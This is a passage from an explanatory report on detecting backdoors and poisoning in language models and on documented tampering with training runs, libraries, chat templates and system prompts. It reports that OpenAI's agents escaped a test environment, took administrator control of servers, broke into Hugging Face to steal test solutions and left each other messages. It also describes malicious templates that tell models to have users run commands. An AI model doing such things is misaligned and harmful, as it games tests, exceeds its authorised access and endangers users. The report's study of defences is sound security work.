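Reading the training data was the only method that worked without inside knowledge. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, so that the poisoned ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data. The resulting models still showed the loyalty 55.5% to 64.5% of the time. For each mix, Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, rated 100 random conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were as training data. Its instructions didn't mention loyalty or politics.

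At the highest share of poison, five of the seven conversations that got the top rating were poisoned. At the middle share, three of five were, and at the lowest, one of three. Random samples of this size would contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of the poisoned ones, and one correct alarm is enough to start an investigation.

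The monitor also gave its top rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, or about 2%. That is tolerable for a fine-tuning dataset, where people can read what the monitor flags, but pretraining datasets are too large for that. Olmo's filtered web collection has 9.7 billion documents, so a 2% rate would produce about 194 million false alarms. Reviewers could easily miss the few hundred poisoned documents that a simple backdoor needs.

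A dishonest developer can also publish a cleaned version of the data. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that because data are easy to check, auditors should expect an attacker to delete the poisoned examples after training. Lamerton and Roger mention that an attacker can also evade the monitor by passing a trait to a model through examples that look harmless. Publishing the data therefore helps most against an outsider or employee who poisoned the data without the developer's knowledge. If the developer is the attacker, outsiders need evidence that the published data are complete.

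### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behavior in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), where the model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Three of four teams discovered the objective. One way to find it was to use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Asking the model directly failed under realistic conditions.

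This result is more hopeful than Lamerton and Roger's, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The teams also knew they were taking part in an audit. Someone who downloads a model from a respected company has much less reason to spend days looking for a hidden objective.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so they could repeat the game many times. They made 56 altered versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviors in four ways. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

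With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most useful added tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another language model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text outside the chat format. White-box tools helped less. They raised the average rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models with the stronger kind, white-box tools made the agent slightly worse, because they distracted it or produced evidence it couldn't interpret. Sheshadri and colleagues think this problem may shrink as agents improve.

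The hardest models to audit had learned their behavior from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. The agent's average success rate on them was 22.2%. Lamerton and Roger's models also learned from example conversations, and they showed their behavior only in a much rarer situation than most of the situations in AuditBench.

All 56 models had a planted behavior, so these rates don't show how often the agent would accuse an innocent one.

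### Probes and trigger scanners

To build a linear probe for planted misbehavior, researchers record a model's internal activity on pairs of contrasting texts, such as an honest and a deceptive answer, and find the direction that separates the activity on one kind of text from the activity on the other. They then measure how far the activity on a new prompt lies along that direction.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reviews results in which probes reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a probe scores a randomly chosen triggered prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. An outsider has no triggered prompts to try, so a probe is more useful for detecting them while the model is running than for inspecting a file of weights.

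The method also depends on the model representing its planted behavior as something like deception. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon describes trying such a probe on backdoored models from a public contest. Harmless but unusual strings set it off about as well as real triggers did.

Microsoft's February 2026 scanner looks for the trigger itself and needs no examples. Language models tend to memorize some of their training data, so when the scanner gives a backdoored model only the markers that normally open a chat, the model often responds with pieces of the text that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects recurring phrases and inserts each one into ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off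 the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

Microsoft's scanner missed five of the 41 poisoned models with a fixed output, or 12%. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights. Microsoft warns that the scanner is weaker when the planted output varies, and recommends using it along with other defenses. The scanner also fails if the model hasn't memorized the poisoned examples, so it would miss a backdoor that someone wrote directly into the weights, because there are no examples to memorize.

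Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searches for the trigger without running the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, a statistic calculated from the fine-tuned model's weights ranked a word or fragment from the trigger first in the vocabulary. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the triggers, so it is unlikely to have been tailored to them. But the two models tested were tiny by current standards, and an attacker who penalized the statistic during training could push another word into first place.

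Hughes and colleagues tested several methods on a few hundred backdoored models. They could easily tell that many of the models were odd. For example, some were unusually easy to talk into harmful answers. Finding the trigger was much harder, even though the defenders knew what the attacker wanted. A standard search for a prompt that stops the model from refusing never recovered the planted trigger, and neither did the team's own variant. Both kept finding other prompts with the same effect. Another method, which also measured how each token affects the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

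They go further and argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Models contain countless harmless conditional behaviors, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt asks for Spanish, and a search for any conditional behavior would find all of them. The argument seems too strong as a general rule, since using Microsoft's scanner doesn't require knowing the purpose. But these harmless behaviors do explain why a search without a target produces so many false leads.

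### A public hunt

In early 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors it had planted in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion weights. It also provided a small practice model. Entrants could download the weights or use a service that returned the models' answers and internal activity. They knew every model had a backdoor, and they could get the original DeepSeek-V3 for comparison.

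In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, tushard reports that about 15 people solved the practice model, three found the trigger and behavior of the first large model, and nobody fully solved the other two. The first large model was trained to play the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which the cells of a grid live or die by fixed rules. When a prompt contained a board made of the letter O and periods, the model worked out the next position.

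*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one entrant solved this model. Weeks of prompting it and studying its internal activity failed. On the last day, the entrant subtracted the original DeepSeek-V3's weights from the altered model's and looked for the tokens that the difference responded to most strongly. Many contained an O or a period, and the entrant used Google's Gemini model to guess the game from them. The entrant wonders whether anyone could have done this without the original model. An outsider who suspects DeepSeek itself has no such original to compare against.

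The false leads were often convincing. One of tushard's experiments asked the first model for a function that checks passwords. The model normally wrote one that compared scrambled versions of the passwords, which is safer, but when the system prompt gave the year as 2025, it wrote one that compared the passwords in plain text. Jane Street had not planted this behavior, though it looked very much like the date-triggered backdoor from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, as did the greeting "Hello.", but 2026 did not. The team that zxsimon describes found a string that made the same model repeat "ODE", and checked that the search failed on the original DeepSeek-V3. The team had doubts about this result, which had no connection to the Game of Life.

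### A substitute for the honest twin

Most of these difficulties would shrink if outsiders had an honest model to compare with. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to make one. They take a public model that they assume is clean, possibly from another developer, and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behavior without the planted one. For a new prompt $x$, they calculate

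$$s(x) = \sum_l \big\|h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\|,$$

where $h_l$ is the activity in layer $l$. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also get high scores, so an auditor can discover the subject without guessing the trigger. One test model quoted Voldemort when users expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of the activity, prompts that set off this backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and similar prompts that did not set it off scored 3.7 above.

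Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this method and measured how well the top ten matched the hidden behavior, on a scale from 0 to 1. For eight backdoors, scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. They also tested the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B for censorship of political subjects, which would come from the original developer, and the score was 0.49. An attacker who trained the suspect model to keep its activity close to the public model's couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

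Haselhorst and colleagues made the test easier than a real audit by asking for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would include some, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for a narrow loyalty like Lamerton and Roger's. The method also ranks prompts for every model, clean or not, so someone has to examine the top prompts and decide whether anything is wrong. If the public model has the same hidden behavior as the suspect model, the comparison may not reveal it.

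### Less secure code from DeepSeek-R1

Tests of DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, show both what outsiders can learn from weights and what they can't. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks. The system prompt included a sentence that said whom the code was for, which had no bearing on the tasks. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of this sentence and ran each task five times with each version.

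When the prompt included no politically sensitive details, 19% of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote was vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied.

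The evidence for a pattern is stronger than the evidence for any single number. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, and among 121 versions, one or two gaps as large as the one for Tibet could arise by chance. Chance is less likely to explain why several related subjects had the same effect. A language model graded the answers and agreed with a human on 91% of a sample of 85.

Because CrowdStrike had the weights, it could run the model without DeepSeek's app or servers, which ruled out a filter there as the cause of the refusals. It could also read the model's reasoning, which sometimes contained a complete plan for the code just before the refusal. Anyone can repeat the tests on the same weights to check the results.

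CrowdStrike couldn't determine why the code got worse. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code for particular groups. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for that purpose may have accidentally given the names of these groups negative associations that spread to unrelated tasks. An intentional backdoor that makes code slightly worse for certain customers could produce the same statistics. The weights contain the cause of the behavior but no record of anyone's intent, so an investigator would need training data, internal messages or witnesses to establish it.

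The distinction may not matter much to a user, since a company in Tibet gets worse code either way. It does matter for deciding whether to trust the developer's other models, and for any accusation of sabotage.

### Does openness justify trust?

Releasing a model's weights gives a dishonest developer a reason to hesitate before planting a backdoor, because the developer can't withdraw the copies other people have saved or know what tests will exist in five years. Outsiders can also investigate without permission. CrowdStrike didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation to study its model, and researchers who find a strange behavior can publish it for others to pursue.

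This deterrent is weaker if the developer can explain the behavior as an accident, as it could with an effect like the one in DeepSeek-R1. It is also weaker for a backdoor that only has to work once, since a discovery years later would come too late.

Like the publisher of an adapter, the developer can retrain the model until it passes every public test. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. But if every dishonest developer has trained against that scanner, a clean result leaves the probability at 1%.

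Millions of downloads don't show that anyone has checked a model for backdoors. Most people download a model to use it, and few of them look for hidden triggers. Even a deliberate search can fail. In Jane Street's contest, the entrants knew that each model had a backdoor and had the original for comparison, but two of the three large models went unsolved. The proofs that a trainer can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights don't cover ordinary language models, so a better test may be possible. For now, outsiders have to rely on tests with substantial error rates.

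Finally, a company may publish one version of a model and run a different one on its own servers. An audit of the published file applies to people who run that file. It protects customers of the hosted service only if they can confirm that the service uses the same weights and doesn't add anything to their prompts.

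## Recorded tampering with training runs and model distribution

The backdoors in these experiments were in models that researchers had altered for study. Outside the laboratory, people have tampered with training runs, software libraries, model files and chatbots' instructions. The known cases can be sorted by what the attacker changed:

- Sabotage makes a training run fail or wastes its computing time.
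- Malicious code comes with a model or a software library and attacks the computer that runs it.
- Altered instructions change the text that a model receives along with the user's prompt, and leave its weights alone.
- A learned hidden behavior is in the weights, where training or direct editing put it.

The proofs of undetectability apply only to a model's weights. Most of the public evidence on the cases below comes from the companies involved, and a court seems to have ruled on only one of them.

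### A ByteDance intern and his colleagues' training runs

In August 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed Tian Keyu, an intern on its commercial technology team. The story came out in October, when posts on Chinese social media claimed that an intern had attacked 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. Rogelberg (2024) reported in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* that ByteDance confirmed an intern had interfered with model training but called those figures "seriously exaggerated". The company also said the interference hadn't affected its commercial projects or large models.

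ByteDance then sued Tian. According to TechNode, the company claimed he had altered code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Tian denied any involvement at the time.

The court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract, a sixteenth of the damages ByteDance sought, and to give up all his wages. The Chinese news report *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (凤凰网, 2026) describes these terms, citing a ruling Bloomberg had read. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending on October 13, 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网, 2026).

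Tian gave his own account in a podcast that month. He now admits interfering but rejects the word "poisoning". He says he targeted only one other intern, whom he accuses of shutting down colleagues' jobs. He had GPT write a program that stopped or stalled this intern's jobs, and used it about five times in ten days.

Some of his former colleagues responded with a long document that describes something much worse. 君泽 (2026), in *AI创业，道德有价值吗？*, summarizes their allegations. They date the start of the tampering to March 2024, three months earlier than ByteDance does. The first target was LlamaGen, an image-generation project, where they say Tian added noise to the weights of a model that the project used to process text. In April he allegedly moved on to Goku, a video-generation project, and made several changes to its training:

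- The optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the weights, moved them in the direction that increased the error.
- Each adjustment was twice as large as it should have been, while the logs showed normal values.
- The program shuffled the data according to the current time instead of a fixed number, so nobody could repeat a failed run exactly.
- Very occasionally, one machine skipped a step in which it should have synchronized with the others, and the whole job froze.

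The colleagues say they found the scripts for this in Tian's directory. *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义* (快科技, 2026) describes how the problems were discovered. LlamaGen's runs kept failing until its lead author downloaded the text model again from Hugging Face, and a later check showed that someone had altered the copy on the shared drive. The cause of Goku's problems took longer to find, and engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle searched for it until a breakthrough on July 30. The scripts could also replace files in PyTorch, the software library that ran the training, and then restore the files' original dates.

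These are one side's claims, and 快科技 warns that they need the original evidence and a court's judgment to be confirmed. 凤凰网 checked three of the people who testified by name and found that two were joint first authors of Goku. That makes them well placed to know what happened, but they also have a grievance. The colleagues published the document after the ruling that Bloomberg read, so the ruling can't count as an endorsement of the document.

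Even by Tian's account, an intern could interfere with a colleague's training run. If the colleagues are right, he could also change weights, the training program and the source of its random numbers. The random-coin proofs require no more access than that, though he would have used it for something much cruder than a cryptographic backdoor.

The time it took to find the cause is also worrying. According to the colleagues, the runs failed visibly for more than four months while engineers searched for the reason. A backdoor doesn't make a run fail, so engineers would have had no reason to start searching. LlamaGen's problem was easier because its authors could get a clean copy of the damaged file, whereas Goku was a new model in training and had no clean copy to compare with.

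### Malicious code in machine-learning software

The developers of PyTorch, the library that most researchers use to train models, publish an experimental build every night. People who installed this build on Linux with the usual installer between December 25 and December 30, 2022, also got a malicious program. An outsider had uploaded a package to PyPI, the public index of Python software, under the same name as a component that PyTorch kept on its own server, and the installer downloaded the public one. The program collected files, including login keys, and information about the computer, and sent them off the machine.

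PyTorch's maintainers announced the tampering on December 31 and said that the stable version of the library was safe. An outsider had carried it out without needing access to PyTorch's own code. The person apparently responsible described it as security research.

In December 2024, attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into four releases of Ultralytics, a popular library for recognizing objects in pictures. They first got in through the project's automated build process, which turns source code into the package that users install, and later used a stolen publishing credential. Users noticed that their machines were doing work they hadn't asked for. The miner wasn't in the public source code, so reviewing that code wouldn't have revealed it, just as reading the clean source of Thompson's compiler wouldn't have revealed his backdoor.

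On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and cloud credentials. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call many companies' language models in the same way, and it belongs more to the software around models than to training. The maintainers traced the break-in to a compromised security scanner in their build process. The theft was discovered quickly because a bug made the malicious code keep starting copies of itself until a developer's computer ran out of memory.

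The evidence in all three cases consists of the maintainers' statements and the malicious packages, which outsiders could download and analyze. This is better evidence than a company's description of events on its own servers. It also shows that the attackers wanted credentials and mined currency, which are worth money immediately. No maintainer reported that the code had altered a model.

The malicious PyTorch package could, in principle, have planted backdoors in models, because it ran with the permissions of whoever installed it, on machines where people train models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted backdoors by changing only the code that computes the loss, which is part of libraries like PyTorch. Stolen cloud credentials may also let an attacker into the storage where a company keeps its checkpoints, even weeks after everyone has uninstalled the package.

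### What OpenAI's agents reached at Hugging Face

AI agents acting on their own carried out the most serious known intrusion into model distribution. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the test's solutions.

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to July 13. The company published its first statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16, when it didn't yet know whose agents they were. It reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), and had verified that its published software packages were clean. It was still working out whether the agents had reached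 customers' data.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on July 19, contacted Hugging Face the next day, and went public on July 21. Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The only customer content the agents opened was some search records and five datasets that seemed connected to the test. Hugging Face said that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

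OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion says that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also had administrator-level access to one cluster of machines. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that they gained write access to source code as well as read access. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes that had reached users.

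I would separate what the agents were able to change from what they did change.

On the second question, the later account is stronger than the first statement. By then investigators had recovered some of the agents' logs, so they could read what the agents had tried to do as well as look for damage. The agents were also trying to get answers to a test, which gave them no reason to alter a model. But as Dubach notes, such a finding covers only the records that investigators examined.

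All of this evidence comes from company statements, but the two companies have different interests and separate logs. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, and OpenAI had CrowdStrike validate its key findings.

For someone who downloads models, a clean result means only that these agents apparently didn't replace or edit the files on the site. If a publisher had uploaded a backdoored model in June, it would have passed the same check in July, because nobody had tampered with it since.

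OpenAI's report also describes an episode that bears more directly on training. On June 26, before the break-in at Hugging Face, agents first took administrator-level control of a server inside OpenAI that supplied software packages to training and evaluation runs. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the evaluation, but the staff on call advised that it didn't have to stop. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, after it crashed.

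OpenAI says the agents used the server to run commands and leave each other messages. Someone with the same control of the server and a different goal could presumably have replaced a package that training runs install, which is roughly what happened to PyTorch's users in 2022. Banerjee and Aarne had already listed AI agents among the possible attackers on a training pipeline, and OpenAI's account now documents agents having this kind of access.

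### A scan of 3.27 million repositories

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a search of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The search found five malicious models from two publishers, all in the GGUF format. By the next day, the five models had a total of 2,428 downloads.

The first publisher, whom Düzgün calls Mir2k, uploaded two models and hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of each file. Software that loads the model never reads that part, so the model works normally. On the day of the scan, Mir2k also changed the chat template, a short piece of code in the file that formats the conversation as text for the model. The new template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command for the user to run, which would start the hidden program.

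The second publisher, timdedid, used only the template. When the user's message contains a certain phrase, the template adds an instruction to download and run a script, which a coding agent can carry out but a chat-only model can't.

To a user, timdedid's models behave like models with a backdoor, because they have a trigger and a planted response, but anyone who opens the template can read both. They can work without any training of the weights, because language models already follow instructions. Düzgün's free tool removes the template and the hidden program and leaves the weights unchanged.

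The evidence doesn't establish the headline's "2400+ victims". Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges, and one person or an automated program can download a file many times. Anyone who downloaded one of Mir2k's models before November 26 had the hidden program on their disk, but apparently no instruction that would have led them to start it. The scan doesn't show how many people ran anything.

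The count of five also comes from one researcher, and nobody else seems to have published a repeat of the scan. Other researchers have confirmed only that such attacks are possible. Düzgün cites Pillar Security, which demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates in 2025, and a 2026 study by Fogel and colleagues that tested the method on 18 models.

Separate evidence shows that criminals use Hugging Face to spread malware. In spring 2026, somebody uploaded a fake copy of OpenAI's privacy filter. It was available for 18 hours, and people who loaded it ran a program that stole their browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallet recovery phrases. The security company HiddenLayer linked the upload to six others that imitated or borrowed the names of popular models, and Hugging Face disabled them all.

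Those uploads don't appear among Düzgün's five because the scan covered only what was online on one day in November. Five in 3,273,389, or about one in 655,000, is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of models that are malicious. Many repositories also contain no GGUF files, and hiding a program after the weights, as Mir2k did, works only in that format. Most importantly, the scan checked for suspicious templates and extra data but didn't test what the weights had learned, so a model with a backdoor in its weights and an ordinary template would have passed.

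### Unauthorized instructions at xAI

Companies that host chatbots also add instructions to each conversation, usually in a system prompt that users don't see. Twice in 2025, xAI said someone had changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without permission.

In February, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and the company reversed it. On May 14, Grok began to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said the cause was an unauthorized change, made early that morning, that had bypassed its review process. It promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began to publish Grok's prompts.

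The evidence for both incidents is xAI's own account of what its staff did. Outsiders could see the effects, but they have no way to check whether the May change was unauthorized, as the company said. xAI didn't publicly name the person behind it.

This was tampering by an insider, but it didn't change the weights. xAI could read the bad instruction and delete it, which nobody can do with a behavior that a model has learned. Users noticed the May change within hours because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations. They might never have noticed an instruction that made answers slightly worse for only a few customers.

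### Has anyone caught a learned backdoor?

| Case | Kind | Who had access | What gave it away | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Sabotage | An intern | Training runs failed | Civil ruling under appeal, partial admission, colleagues' allegations |
| PyTorch nightly build, 2022 | Malicious code | An outsider who uploaded a package | A public package with the same name as PyTorch's own | Maintainers' statement, the package |
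| Ultralytics, 2024 | Malicious code | Outsiders in the build process | Unexpected use of users' machines | Maintainers' statements, the packages |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | Malicious code | Outsiders with publishing access | A crash | Maintainers' statement, the packages |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Intrusion with no known change to models | OpenAI's agents | Security alerts | Both companies' statements |
| Mir2k's models, 2026 | Malicious code and altered instructions | The publisher | A scan of files | One researcher's report |
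| timdedid's models, 2026 | Altered instructions | The publisher | A scan of files | One researcher's report |
| Grok, 2025 | Altered instructions | Apparently an insider | Users saw the prompt or odd answers | Company statements |

None of these incidents involved hidden behavior that a model had learned. There seems to be no publicly documented attack in which someone secretly trained or edited a backdoor into a model's weights and used it against real users.

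In 2023, the French company Mithril Security edited an open-weight model to give a false answer about the first person on the moon, and uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. Mithril did this as a demonstration and said so. DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions certain groups, but the security company CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended effect of training.

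OpenAI says that the research model that set up a new message board in July was trained while an earlier board was in use. The model may have learned to do this during training. If so, it learned a behavior that OpenAI did not want and did not notice in time, but that nobody planted.

The absence of documented attacks has several possible explanations. Attackers may not bother, because malware is easier and brings results sooner. They may have succeeded without anyone noticing. Or companies may have found backdoors and kept quiet. This last explanation is plausible because ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after rumors had spread. A company that discovered a backdoor in its main product would have much more to lose by announcing it.

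### What a count of known cases can show

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of access exists. The recorded cases show that an intern could interfere with a training run at a large company, and that outsiders could get their code onto the machines of people who train models. Estimating how often attackers plant backdoors is much harder, because the estimate depends on how likely people are to find one.

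Suppose there are $K$ backdoored models in use, and each has the same independent probability $p$ of discovery. The probability that nobody finds any of them is

$$(1-p)^K.$$

Someone might think it equally likely that there are no backdoored models and that there are 100. If each backdoor has a 5% chance of discovery, the probability of finding none of the 100 is about 0.6%, so a lack of discoveries should convince this person that the 100 almost certainly don't exist. But if the chance of discovery is one in 1,000, the probability of finding none is about 90%, and the same lack of discoveries should lower this person's estimate of the probability that the 100 exist only from 50% to 47.5%.

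For the same reason, the record can't show which kinds of attack are most common. If attackers commit 100 acts of sabotage and plant 100 backdoors, and investigators discover half of the sabotage but only 1% of the backdoors, the record will contain 50 cases of sabotage and one backdoor. Most of the cases in the table came to light because something visibly went wrong or a scanner recognized something in a file, and a good backdoor is designed to avoid both.

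Security researchers could estimate how many malicious files exist, including undetected ones, by running two scanners that work in different ways and comparing the results. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations. If one search finds 20 animals, a second finds 15, and 10 are in both, the estimated population is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. However, the method assumes that every animal, or file, is about equally easy to find, so the estimate leaves out backdoors that neither scanner can detect. It also can't be calculated if the scanners find nothing.

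Researchers can measure a test's detection rate, $p$, directly by planting backdoors themselves and counting how many the test finds, as Microsoft did with its scanner. If someone ran that scanner on every suitable model on Hugging Face and found no confirmed backdoors, that would be good evidence that simple backdoors with a fixed output are rare there, but not that backdoored models trained to pass the scanner are rare.

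A backdoor can also be discovered without testing the model. Tian's colleagues say they found scripts in a directory, and the investigators at Hugging Face recovered logs from a machine the agents had used. But a careful person who works alone and deletes the evidence might leave no such traces, and we can learn almost nothing from the known cases about how many such people there are.

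## What signatures and provenance records establish

Some attackers alter a model after it has been trained, or publish their own model under someone else's name. A user can often detect this by checking the records that come with the model, without having to test it.

IBM signs every checkpoint it puts on Hugging Face for Granite 4.0, its family of open-weight language models.

### The records for one release

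The simplest record is a hash. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight produces a different string, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same string. A user who has IBM's hash for a file can calculate the hash of the downloaded copy and compare the two.

One signature can cover every file in a model release. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The signing program hashes each file, lists the hashes, and signs the list. If someone later changes one character in the tokenizer, its hash no longer matches the list. If they also correct the list, the signature no longer matches, and they would need the signer's credentials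 to make a new one.

A signature protects only the files the publisher signed. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some files, such as the weights, and leave out templates and settings because they expect people to edit them. An attacker can then change the template that wraps every prompt, and the signature check will still pass.

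A developer can manage its own signing key or use a signing service called Sigstore. An employee logs in with an ordinary account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. Sigstore also records the identity and the signature in a transparency log, as *Sentry* (2025) explains, so a company can search it for signatures it didn't authorize. IBM tells Granite users to check that the signer was Granite.Preview@ibm.com and that IBM's own login service confirmed that identity. IBM still calls the feature experimental.

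A build record describes how somebody produced a file. For Granite, it would list the training program, the hashes of the datasets and the hash of the resulting checkpoint. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for ordinary software, has build levels that reflect how hard such a record is to fake:

- Level 0 means there is no record.
- At level 1 there is a record, but the developer could have written anything in it.
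- At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the record.
- At level 3 the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from the people whose code it runs.

This scheme is an awkward fit for models because training has several stages, and each stage would need its own record, with hashes linking it to the next.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* lists six areas: models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. IBM has published details of Granite 4.0 and its datasets in a machine-readable format, but says it does not yet have a full bill of materials. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) argues that such a document should bind datasets cryptographically and not just describe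 them. Including a dataset's hash commits the developer to one exact copy, whereas giving only its name would let the developer show auditors a cleaned copy later.

### How common the records are

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all of its own models in NGC, its model catalog, since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's model hub, in which authors upload a model as usual and the hub automatically signs it under their account's identity. Hugging Face uses a different system, in which publishers sign their changes to a repository, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024).

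A signature has no effect until someone checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers have begun to sign models, but that companies running them still have to set up the checks by hand.

Good bills of materials are rarer. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, using a tool to assemble a bill for each model from whatever its publisher had posted. The average completeness score was 54.3 out of 100, and no model scored above 68.7. About 39% of the bills named a dataset, 25% gave training settings, and only 211 contained a meaningful description of the model. Even these scores overstate the quality of the bills, because the tool counts completed fields without checking whether the entries are true.

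### An edited model under a lookalike name

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, explains how Mithril Security made a model in 2023 that gives a false answer about the moon landing. The company edited GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a fact by making a rank-1 change to a weight matrix. It gave ROME the subject "first man who landed on the moon" and the new answer "Yuri Gagarin". On ToxiGen, a test about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1%. ToxiGen doesn't test knowledge of the moon landing, so this result shows only that the edit did little damage elsewhere.

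Hugging Face allows only EleutherAI's administrators to upload under that name, so the team used "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page included a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI, but it didn't disclose that the model had been rigged to spread false information.

The OMS standard didn't exist yet. If it had, and EleutherAI had signed the original model, a school that wanted a history chatbot could have had its installation script check for EleutherAI's signature. The edited model would have failed that check even if Mithril had signed it, because Mithril could not have signed as EleutherAI.

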